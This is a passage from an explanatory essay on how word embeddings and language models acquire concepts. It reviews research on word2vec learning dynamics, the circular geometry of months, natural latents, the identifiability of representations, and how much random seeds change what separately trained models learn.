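The numerator is the difference between how often the two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent. The denominator is the average of those two frequencies. The entry is 0 if the words are independent. In the invented text, "cat" occurred with "fur" 9 times instead of the expected 5, so the entry for that pair is 0.57. The entry for "cat" and "wheel" is −1.33.

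This target behaves much like PMI but stays between −2 and 2. A pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of minus infinity. "Okapi" and "Tuesday", which had a PMI of 13.3 because of a single coincidence, get just under 2. The bounds limit how much one coincidence can distort the result, though the pair still gets nearly the highest possible score.

"Cat" with "fur" is the same pair as "fur" with "cat", so the table is symmetric and breaks down into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector gives every word a positive or negative score, and its eigenvalue, λ, measures how much of the table that eigenvector accounts for. The value in a cell is the product of its two words' scores and λ, summed over all the eigenvectors.

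During training, the embeddings acquire these components separately. If *s*² is the current size of a component in the embeddings, its rate of growth is

*s*² × (λ − *s*²)

While the component is tiny, the bracket is almost equal to λ, and the component grows exponentially. As it approaches λ, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. It gets halfway at about

*t* = (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²)

where *s*² is now its starting size. The table shows when a strong and a weak component arrive, for two different starting sizes.

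| Starting size, *s*² | Arrival if λ = 2 | Arrival if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 7.3 | 26.2 |
| 0.0001 | 5.0 | 17.0 |

Increasing the starting size a hundredfold makes both components appear about a third earlier, but the strong one still appears long before the weak one. The model continues to learn components in order of strength until it has used every dimension of its embeddings. A model with 200 numbers per word ends up with the 200 strongest components, and stopping its training early has the same effect as giving it shorter vectors.

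### What a random start can change

If the starting weights are small enough, the seed has little influence on the outcome beyond slightly changing the timing and determining how the whole space is rotated. The penalty depends only on the dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change them. Two runs can therefore give "walrus" completely different lists of numbers and still place it at the same distance from "seal".

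In this model, chance has almost no effect on which categories arise. Strictly, the formula applies only to embeddings that line up with the eigenvectors from the start. However, Karkada and colleagues argue that random embeddings line up while they are still tiny, so the difference between random and aligned starts vanishes as the starting size goes to zero. They derived this by dropping some small terms, and only conjecture that the argument can be made rigorous.

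The formula also implies that chance can affect which component the model learns first when two are about equally strong. A component of strength 0.95 could overtake one of strength 1 that starts at a millionth by starting only about twice as large, whereas a component of strength 0.5 would have to start more than 13,000 times as large to overtake one of strength 2 with that same start. The order hardly matters in the end if the model has room for both components, but if it has room for only one, a small random difference at the start can decide which it learns.

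An exact tie is worse because there is no leading component. This happens in the earlier toy text where "small" and "large" divided the words as strongly as "fur" and "wheel" did. A model with one number per word might separate animals from vehicles or small things from large ones. It might also learn a mixture, with "cat" at one end, "bus" at the other, and "dog" and "car" together in the middle. All of these fit the table equally well, so the random seed would determine which one the model learns.

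Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same task from different random weights. With small starting weights, the two networks had different patterns in individual units but represented the similarities between items almost identically. With large ones, they made the same predictions but represented the similarities differently. Some of the initial randomness survives training when the weights start large, because nothing in the task removes it.

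### Two billion words of Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested their model on English Wikipedia. They dropped articles shorter than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles and 2 billion words, and limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words. They trained both ordinary word2vec and the simplified version, using 200 numbers to represent each word.

The components appeared close to the predicted times, even though word2vec's usual starting weights are not tiny and its training steps, based on batches of examples, are noisy. The words nearest the first component were names, such as "jones", "scott" and "david". Those nearest the second included "government", "council" and "republic", and those nearest the third included "located", "adjacent" and "near". The researchers describe these components as biography, government and geography. Both models also had a component for war,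 around the tenth or eleventh, with words such as "combat", "enemy" and "artillery".

These are topics more than categories. "Government" and "established" are different kinds of words that appear in the same articles. The contexts covered 32 neighbouring words, and wide windows are known to favour topics. The strongest component, people's names, presumably also reflects the many biographies on Wikipedia, so a model trained on recipes would start with a different topic.

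By the hundredth component, the word lists no longer make sense to a reader. Word2vec's list included "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", and the simplified model's included "doctor", "disc", "oregon" and "serial". These components are as well defined mathematically as the first three, and they help the model fit its table. So a model can learn a pattern that matches no concept a person would recognise.

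We could learn little about word2vec from the simplified model if it performed much worse, so the researchers compared the two on a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Word2vec got 68.0 per cent right and the simplified model 65.1. Breaking down the target table directly, without training, got 66.3 per cent. This is probably the study's best evidence that chance matters little here, because the direct calculation has no random starting weights and does nearly as well as word2vec. Breaking down a table of raw PMI values got only 8.4 per cent, and setting the negative values to zero raised this to 50.6.

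The theory depends heavily on weighting errors equally. Karkada and colleagues don't know which components a model would learn under most other weightings, or in what order. Word2vec's usual settings come close enough to equal weighting for the theory to work well, though the components mix slightly during training.

### Shared directions and random differences

If a vector's individual components don't represent concepts, something else in the space must. Word2vec completes analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. Starting with the vector for "Paris", subtracting "France" and adding "Japan" should give a point near "Tokyo". This works when the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country is about the same for every pair.

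Karkada and colleagues took sets of roughly thirty word pairs, such as "went" and "going", and calculated the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair. They made a table of the dot products between these differences. If all the differences were identical, the table would have a single non-zero eigenvalue. If the differences were unrelated random vectors, the eigenvalues would fall in a continuous band whose edges random-matrix theory can predict. For thirty random vectors with 200 numbers each, the band runs from about 0.38 to 1.92 times the average eigenvalue.

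The real tables had both a band like that of random vectors and one eigenvalue well above it. This outlier corresponded almost entirely to the average difference, the direction the pairs share. But thirty pairs is a small sample for a theory about very large tables, and the researchers adjusted the width of the band by hand to fit, so the match is only suggestive.

They also found that as a model acquires more components, the shared direction at first stands out more, because a few strong components carry most of it. For verb tenses, many of these components relate to history or change over time. Later components mainly add differences specific to each pair, which makes the shared direction harder to distinguish. The kinds of analogy whose shared direction stood out most at its peak also tended to get the highest scores. But a model doesn't always get worse at analogies after that peak, because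 a larger space has fewer rival words close to "Tokyo".

Some of the noise in this account is presumably chance variation in the text, and some is irregular usage. Some may be useful information about particular words, which is noise only if you are looking for tense. For example, "going" appears in "going to rain", and "went" has no matching use. None of the noise comes from random starting weights, because the researchers calculated these vectors directly from the table.

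The difference in tense is therefore a direction spread over several of the units the model acquires, not a unit of its own. It is mixed with everything else that distinguishes the words, and how clearly it stands out depends on how many components the model has. This fits the view that concepts emerge from statistics, although they do so by fixed rules once someone has chosen the text and the settings.

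### From word vectors to transformers

Unlike word2vec, today's chatbots predict each token from the whole passage before it. Their architecture, the transformer, has a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended the theory to this task in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. Their table has a row for every word and a column for every passage that might precede it. Each entry records whether the word ever follows the passage in the training text, not how often. They then subtract each column's average. In a small artificial data set with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the table's strongest component separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

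They call every component a concept, but accept that many have no meaning a person would recognise. Familiar categories tend to appear as combinations of positive or negative scores on the components. In their example, "animal" corresponds to a negative score on one component, "mammal" to negative scores on two, and "feline" to negative scores on three. This agrees with the Wikipedia results, where a recognisable concept also involved several components.

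However, the theory leaves out most of what distinguishes a transformer. It assumes that training can move the vector for each passage freely, whereas a real model has to compute that vector from the passage's words using the same weights for every passage. In real text, nearly every long passage occurs only once, so nearly every column would contain a single 1. If the vectors could move freely, training would then place two paraphrases together only if the same word happened to follow both. The ability to treat new sentences like old ones must therefore come from the shared weights, which the theory omits. The result that stronger components are learned sooner also assumes a squared error, not the −log *p* penalty that language models use.

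*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) kept more of the architecture and split the changes that training makes to a token's embedding into parts, according to how much context each part depends on. The simplest part depends only on which tokens tend to come next. Others depend on the next token together with one other token in the context, or two, and so on. When the starting weights are small, each extra token multiplies a part's starting size by another small number. If a typical weight is 0.01, a part that involves one context token starts at roughly a hundredth the size of the simplest part, and one that involves two starts at a ten-thousandth. As the weights grow, the more complicated parts catch up.

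In a small network that learned to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 40, the numbers' embeddings first formed a line in numerical order, because neighbouring numbers lead to similar sums. Later, odd and even numbers also separated. In a version of the task where sums wrapped round, like hours on a clock, each number led to every answer equally often, so the simplest statistics couldn't distinguish one number from another. At first, all the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction. They spread out into a ring only once the network began to use both numbers in a pair together.

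In one of these tests, a network with attention alone formed orderly embeddings for clock arithmetic but still failed the task. Orderly embeddings therefore don't show that a model can use that order.

Yao and colleagues also trained a transformer with 0.7 billion weights on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English. For 200 of the most frequent tokens, they compared the similarity of their embeddings with the similarity of the tokens that followed them. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked early in training, and then settled at a lower level. Statistics involving one other context token continued to predict the embedding similarities fairly well. This pattern fits the theory, though the categories of very frequent tokens are mostly not in dispute.

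Seeds matter more in this work than in the word2vec model because they affect what the network learns, not only when it learns it. In the arithmetic tasks, Yao and colleagues found that changing only the seed could substantially change how the embeddings were arranged. They trace this to regular waves that rise and fall as one counts through the numbers. The fastest wave changes sign at every step and so separates odd from even, while slower waves give other groupings, and different seeds lead to different waves. In clock arithmetic, many of these waves fit the task equally well, so this looks like the problem of ties again.

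Ordinary language has nothing like the symmetry of a clock, so its strongest components probably differ in strength. Many of the weaker ones must be nearly equal, because the Wikipedia table had 4,795 eigenvalues that were zero or positive, all within a limited range. Small changes in the sample of text can thoroughly mix components of nearly equal strength, while barely affecting one whose strength is far from the others. If chance shapes a model's categories, it probably affects the fine distinctions captured by these weaker components rather than broad categories like war or government.

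### Checkpoints of real models

Researchers can also save copies of a large model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and see what has formed by each one. Papadimitriou and Prince (2026) did this for the embeddings of two openly available models, Pythia and OLMo, in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. The similarities between embeddings quickly came to match measures of meaning and grammar. Frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", reached their final positions sooner than rarer words, which kept some trace of their random starting vectors.

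The equations in *Context Staircase* suggest why rare words have noisier embeddings. A token's embedding changes at a speed proportional to how often the token occurs, so if "Tuesday" is a hundred times as common as "okapi", its embedding initially moves about a hundred times as fast. Optimizers used in practice partly even this out, but a rare word's embedding still has few chances to move away from its random starting point. The embedding of "okapi" is therefore noisy both because its few contexts are a poor sample and because it still reflects its random start.

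*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al., 2025) looks beyond the embeddings and tracks features in a model's internal representations across training checkpoints. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns one list of features for many checkpoints, to show when each feature appears. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones tended to form later. The paper describes an early phase in which the model learns simple statistics of the text, followed by one in which it forms features.

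The move from simple to complex agrees with the theory, but many features start together, which looks rather different from components arriving one by one in order of strength. A transformer may not learn the way these small models do. The crosscoder could also cause some of the difference, because it is separately trained from its own random start, and a single feature it finds need not match any single component in the model.

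## Are the categories already present in the text?

In the simple models that researchers can solve mathematically, the random start hardly affects the broad outcome, because training almost always picks up the strongest patterns in the word counts. A defender of fixed categories can argue that if any adequate learner would extract the same categories from a given text, those categories were in the text before training began, even if the network started with none. The months of the year are probably the best example of such categories.

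### Why the months form a circle

Several researchers had noticed that language models arrange the twelve months roughly in a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circle to a regularity in ordinary writing. How often two months appear together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. January appears with February about as often as November does with December. The table of counts therefore has translation symmetry, which means that shifting every month by one place leaves it nearly unchanged.

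Word2vec approximately learns the strongest components of such a table. If shifting the months makes no difference to the table, these components are waves that run through the year. The slowest wave rises and falls once a year and comes in two equally strong versions, one that peaks in January and one that peaks in April. January scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, April scores 0 and 1, July −1 and 0, and October 0 and −1. Plotting the two scores against each other places the months on a circle.

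Symmetry alone is not enough for this. If every pair of months occurred together equally often, the table would be perfectly symmetric, but all the waves would be equally strong and no circle would stand out. Association also has to fade as the interval grows. On Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially, and for that case Karkada and colleagues derived the amplitude of the wave that completes *n* cycles a year:

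*a*ₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)]

σ measures how slowly the association fades, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. If σ is 1, or six months, the first three amplitudes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The spread of the points depends on the squares of these numbers, so the circle accounts for about three fifths of the total spread. The second pair of waves bends the circle into a saddle. If σ is only 0.1, the amplitudes are 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33, and the circle is much less prominent. The formula assumes a very large number of evenly spaced points, but the pattern holds with twelve.

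The researchers compared these predictions with embeddings built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and found the circle in both. The theory covers only the word embeddings, and nobody has yet derived the match observed in Gemma.

One exception is "May", which is also a verb. That second meaning shifts its word embedding from the expected position, and Gemma put it near that position only when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. For the American states, the leading components vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. But Gemma's strongest component for the states came from the way software splits words. It reflected whether a name took two tokens, as "New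 York" does, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

### Removing the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months, such as "The course runs from March to June". They describe the experiment as removing those sentences, but they edited the table of counts instead, setting every cell that pairs one month with another to the value expected by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 25,000. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the association values that the researchers had erased.

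The information had survived in the months' relations to other words. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. The researchers explain all this by a latent variable, the time of year, which affects how often many words occur. In their model, word *i* has a peak time *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) × [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

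where *g* is largest at the word's peak and averages zero over the year. For example, suppose "ski" is 50 per cent more common than average in January and 50 per cent less common in July, "beach" is the opposite, and both vary as smooth cosine waves. Averaged over the year, "ski" and "beach" then occur together 12.5 per cent less often than chance. Two words that both peak in January occur together 12.5 per cent more often. The association between any two seasonal words depends only on the interval between their peaks, so the symmetry follows from the latent variable.

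This also explains why erasing the months' cells did so little. There are only 144 of them, whereas a thousand seasonal words fill a million cells with the same annual pattern. That pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the effect of changing 144 cells stays the same. A model with long enough word vectors could still reproduce the edited cells exactly, but one with shorter vectors can capture only the strongest patterns.

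In a smaller test, also with the months' own cells erased, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how strongly they were associated with particular months. The small test therefore shows that such words carry enough information, but it doesn't show that a learner would know to use them. The test with 25,000 words doesn't have this weakness because nobody selected those words for seasonality.

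Analogies survive similar treatment. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier researchers who found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" still leads to "queen" when every sentence that pairs a masculine word with its feminine counterpart is removed from the text. The paper explains this by assuming that each word has a list of two-way attributes, such as royal or not and masculine or feminine. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by its own factor. Because PMI is a logarithm, it turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Changing "man" to "woman" therefore moves the vector by the same amount as changing "king" to "queen".

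With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. Only 256 cells pair a word with the one that differs from it in gender alone. Erasing them removes 0.4 per cent of the table, and every other cell still reflects gender. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the corresponding pairs from a Wikipedia table, accuracy on the analogies fell only slightly. In their artificial model, the analogies still worked well after they added noise and removed 85 per cent of the words, and with them more than 97 per cent of the cells.

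This is strong evidence against one way that chance could shape a concept, which is through the particular sentences that end up in the training text. If the months' order depended on a few hundred sentences, a different sample of text might easily lack it, but a pattern that thousands of words share is very unlikely to disappear by accident. Both groups edited tables and recomputed word embeddings, but neither trained a large language model on text without the relevant sentences, so we don't yet know whether such a model would recover the structure as easily.

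### Music, stars and conventions

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory from shifts to other symmetries. If a set of operations, such as the rotations of a sphere, leaves the table unchanged, those operations determine which patterns the embeddings can contain, and the text determines how strong each pattern is.

They tried this on the chords in 371 chorales by Bach, treating each chord as a word. The symmetry of the 24 major and minor triads consists of moving them all up or down in pitch and swapping major with minor by inversion. When they averaged the table cells that this symmetry treats as equivalent, the averages still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The leading pair of components arranged the chords in the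 circle of fifths, which musicians use to show which keys are closely related. The predicted positions matched the measured ones with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

The night sky is a harder case. Other researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on something like a sphere, matching their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues argued that if the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the models should also contain more finely varying patterns. They found these in the expected order in five of seven models. To look for the source in text, they selected from 24 astronomy books four observing guides (131,000 tokens in total) in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together. Embeddings from these guides matched the true positions with an average similarity of 0.55, compared with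 0.22 when the names were shuffled.

This result is weaker than the one for Bach, as the researchers partly concede, because choosing books in which word counts already follow positions in the sky makes a match more likely. A Wikipedia sample about 130 times as long as the guides showed essentially no such relation, because it mostly used the names in other senses. Word counts therefore reflect the sky in only some texts, and a learner's categories still depend on what it reads.

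Storan and colleagues also admit that many families of words will not have such a symmetry. Months and musical keys are among the most regular families. No comparable pattern relates "sofa", "bookend" and "carpet", and it would be rash to conclude from the months that furniture words have an equally definite structure. The analogy results cover a wider range, including verb tenses and plurals, but these are clear-cut contrasts too.

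Another objection is that much of this regularity is conventional. The earth's orbit sets the length of the year, but people divided it into twelve months, and a culture with ten would produce texts with a ring of ten. This counts strongly against the idea that the months exist independently of human practice, but less against the idea that they exist independently of the model, because a calendar shared by millions of people is as much outside the model as the orbit is. Under the strict definition, a fixed category depends on neither the data nor the learner, so the months fall somewhere in between.

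The circle also contains less than a calendar, because it has an order but no starting point or boundaries. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the dates followed the smooth curves that the theory predicts, with no break between 31 March and 1 April.

### Theorems that start from concepts

The symmetry results start from measurable counts. Other theorems describe what a model would learn by predicting text, on the assumption that hidden concepts generate that text.

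*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats each concept as a variable that is either on or off. A passage fixes some of these variables and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is masculine or feminine. Every combination of values has its own token, so the next token determines the value of every concept. This is a strong assumption, since an ambiguous word like "bank" would need to stand for more than one combination.

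They prove that flipping a given switch moves the vector for the next token in the same direction however the other switches are set, except in some directions that the proof can't constrain. The proof assumes that wherever a passage leaves a concept open, the model gives that concept the same odds as it has overall. This holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real ones seldom are. For example, a passage about a monastery changes the odds that the next person is male, even if it doesn't state the person's sex. A second theorem drops this assumption and shows that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights, alone aligns the directions. The theorem applies to a simplified penalty, with the vectors for the passages held fixed.

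Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with more than two values, and they don't require that the text reveal every concept. Their main result is

**f**(*x*) ≈ **A** [log *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*)] + **b**

where **f**(*x*) is the model's representation of a passage *x*, and each *c*ᵢ is one possible combination of values for all the concepts. The table **A** and the vector **b** are the same for every passage. In other words, the representation is approximately a weighted mixture of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would give to each combination after reading *x*.

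The proof assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities of the next token and that the vectors for different tokens are varied enough. The approximation is good only if the passage and the next token together nearly determine the combination of concepts, and the tokens used in the proof differ only slightly in what they reveal about it by themselves. Most of the information must therefore come from the passage.

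Even if all this holds, the mixture may be impossible to undo. Twenty on-off concepts have more than a million combinations, while a representation usually has a few thousand numbers. Liu and colleagues called the transformation invertible in the conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am*, but a table like **A** can be inverted only if there are exactly as many combinations as numbers in the representation.

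The more basic problem is that both theorems assume discrete concepts. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to topics such as sports, politics and technology, and to the way people classify what they read. But the dispute is about whether such categories are definite, and people's classifications are often graded and inconsistent in borderline cases. The theorems describe how a good predictor will represent discrete concepts if those concepts generate the text, so they can't show that discrete concepts do generate it.

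The linear directions found in trained models are weak evidence that the source is discrete. These theorems do predict such directions, and scientists often support an assumption by testing what follows from it, but the test would be convincing only if the alternatives predicted something else. The theory behind the month circle uses a latent variable that changes continuously, and it also predicts that simple linear methods can read off a word's position in the year. In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues combine a continuous season with two-way attributes in a single model, and both structures appear side by side.

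### When two learners must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) do not assume that concepts are discrete. They start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can make the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. They then ask when two learners who differ in this way, Alice and Bob, are still guaranteed to share a particular variable.

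Suppose both learners predict the same data, which has two parts. These could be the two halves of an article. Each learner explains what the halves have in common by some hidden variable. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the variable's value is known, one half gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either half is enough by itself to work out the value.

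Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so measuring either one gives that temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's determines Alice's. Bob's variable captures all the information the two halves share, which includes Alice's value because it can be worked out from either half alone. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

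Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediating variable Bob might use, her variable must be a natural latent. Bob could use the entire first half of the article as his hidden variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so the value of Alice's variable must be recoverable from the first half alone. He could also use the second half, so her value must be recoverable from that half alone too. If the theorems' conditions hold with small errors, one variable still nearly determines the other.

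The hope is that categories work like temperature. The post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of dogs, where the natural latent would be a summary of everything individual dogs have in common. If such a summary exists, two learners who observe enough dogs will likely both learn it, even if nobody built it into them.

How well redundancy holds in text depends on how much one reads. Suppose an article is equally likely to be about winter or summer, which is one bit of uncertainty, and "ski" is three times as likely to appear in a winter article as in a summer one. Seeing the word once makes winter 75 per cent likely but leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Twenty independent clues of the same strength would leave very little. The time of year could therefore be close to a natural latent for long articles but far from one for single sentences, which fits the finding that the month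 circle depends on many words together.

But a natural latent doesn't always exist. Mediation requires the variable to include everything the two halves have in common, while redundancy allows it to include only what each half reveals by itself. Much of what the halves of an article share can't be determined from either half alone. For instance, both may contain faint hints of the author's age, but neither may contain enough to determine it. A variable that leaves the age out then fails mediation, and one that includes it fails redundancy. Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way and make the same predictions about it, but two language models of different sizes don't make exactly the same predictions.

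Where a natural latent does exist, learners share a variable but not necessarily a category. The theorem may guarantee that Alice and Bob both track the temperature of the gas, but it doesn't determine where "warm" begins. Similarly, any learner that reads enough English could recover the time of year, but two such learners could still disagree about whether the last week of September belongs to summer.

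## Do separately trained models arrive at the same concepts?

The circle of months depends on a pattern that thousands of words share, so any two models trained on enough English should both contain it. It is harder to tell whether they share their other concepts, because we can't compare their numbers one by one. Even two runs of word2vec can give "walrus" completely different numbers.

### What the outputs settle

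In its last step, a language model has one vector for the passage so far (the context vector) and one for each token it might predict next (the word vector). A token's score is the dot product of the two, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(word | passage) = exp(**f** · **g**) / Σ exp(**f** · **g**′)

Here **f** is the context vector, **g** is the word's vector, and the sum runs over every word vector **g**′ in the vocabulary.

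Suppose a passage has the context vector (1, 2) and a word has the vector (3, 1), which gives a score of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If we double the first number in every context vector and halve the second, and do the opposite to every word vector, these two become (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and their score is still 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5. Every other score also stays the same, so we couldn't detect the change by questioning the model.

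But the change does affect which passages are close together. The table compares the original passage, A, with two more passages, B and C, using the cosine of the angle between their context vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

| Passage | Vector before | Cosine with A | Vector after | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | 0.80 | (4, 0.5) | 0.94 |
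| C | (0, 1) | 0.89 | (0, 0.5) | 0.45 |

A is closer to C before the change and closer to B after it. So we can't tell from a model's outputs which of its representations are most similar, at least if we measure similarity by angle.

They do settle a good deal else. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, build on a theorem about two models whose vectors are equally long and which give every token the same probability after every passage. The theorem also needs a diversity condition, which is that the context vectors extend in every direction of the space, and so do the differences between word vectors. In that case,

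**f**(*x*) = **A** **f**′(*x*)

for every passage *x*, where **f** and **f**′ are the two models' context vectors and **A** is a single table of numbers with an inverse. In other words, the two models' representations are the same up to a linear transformation, like the doubling and halving above.

Such a transformation can stretch or skew a space, but it keeps parallel lines parallel and flat boundaries flat. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in the other too. The diversity condition is fairly easy to meet, since a model like GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each vector.

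Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models that fail the condition or have vectors of different lengths. In these models, only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores have to match. If no word vector has a component along some direction, the passage vectors can vary along it without changing any prediction, so steps that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another.

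All of this requires exactly equal predictions, which separately trained models never make. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions are not enough for nearly equivalent representations. Suppose two models both give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.999 after some passage. The first gives "Wednesday" 0.00099 and "walrus" 0.00001, and the second does the reverse. If the text followed the first model's probabilities exactly, the second model's average penalty would be only 0.0045 higher, even though its second most likely word is "walrus" instead of "Wednesday". The proof relies on a similar effect. It constructs pairs of models that give the same answers probabilities ever closer to 1, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero while their representations stay just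 as different.

Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. The problem is probably milder for language models, because most passages have several plausible continuations, and a model has to get their relative probabilities right to keep its penalty low. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance between models based on the logarithms of their probabilities, which takes unlikely words into account, and proved that two models close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

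### Training the same model again

The simplest way to measure the effect of chance is to train the same model on the same text many times. For the master's thesis *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained word2vec 128 times on the English Wikipedia, varying the starting weights, the order of the articles and some random choices during training. As the theory of word2vec predicts, the vector for "cat" was entirely different each time, but its cosine similarity with the vector for "dog" hardly changed. It was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs.

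A word's list of nearest neighbours changes more. Of the ten words nearest to "momentum" in one run, eight were among the ten nearest in another. "Relativistic" dropped from tenth place to sixteenth, and "spin" from twelfth to twenty-ninth. Rettenmeier attributed this to small, independent variations in the similarity of each pair of words. The average similarity to "momentum" was 0.650 for "inertia" and 0.633 for "momenta", and each varied by about 0.01 between runs. He calculated from these figures that "inertia" would come first in about 87 per cent of runs and "momenta" in about 12 per cent. "Inelastic", the hundredth word on the list, had practically no chance of coming first.

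Lists of a word's nearest neighbours are easy to misread. Rettenmeier predicted almost exactly how often a word would keep its nearest neighbour while assuming that all pairs of words varied by the same amount. A word loses its neighbours mostly because several of them are at nearly the same distance, so a changed list tells us little about how far the word itself has moved. Whether "inertia" or "momenta" is closest to "momentum" is a matter of chance, but "momentum" ends up among the terms of physics either way.

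Chance mattered more in some languages. With fastText, a related program that also uses fragments of words, analogy scores ranged from 73.7 to 74.8 per cent in English but from 38.6 to 47.4 per cent in Finnish.

Repeating the experiment with language models is much more expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same collection of 300 billion tokens. The random seed changed both the starting weights and how the program shuffled and divided the text, so the study can't separate the two effects.

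Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to read seven kinds of information from the models, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic. The probes did about equally well whatever the seed, and the researchers conclude that the representations remain similar. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two models could arrange the same information quite differently and still get the same probe scores.

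The models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied more. The study measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Kappa may have peaked early because the models were then relying on simple word frequencies, which are nearly the same in every run.

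Yet overall accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in their penalty during training. Two models can therefore earn the same score by getting different questions right. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing, since models this small don't know many of the answers, and it may be less common in today's far larger chatbots. Still, two models with the same information may apply it differently.

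### Pictures and captions

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis were right, it would be good evidence for fixed categories, because what a network learned would depend little on the network or its data.

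Their main evidence used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models.

But the agreement was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one image model and one language model in *Back into Plato's Cave* and got an overlap of 0.135, or 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred.

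Koepke and colleagues use a picture of a car to illustrate why agreement falls as the collection grows. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the image model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption naming the same make and model, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. When the researchers compared the nearest one per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap. Agreement did not fall in this way between models trained on the same kind of data, which suggests that much of the difference comes from whether a model learns from pictures or text.

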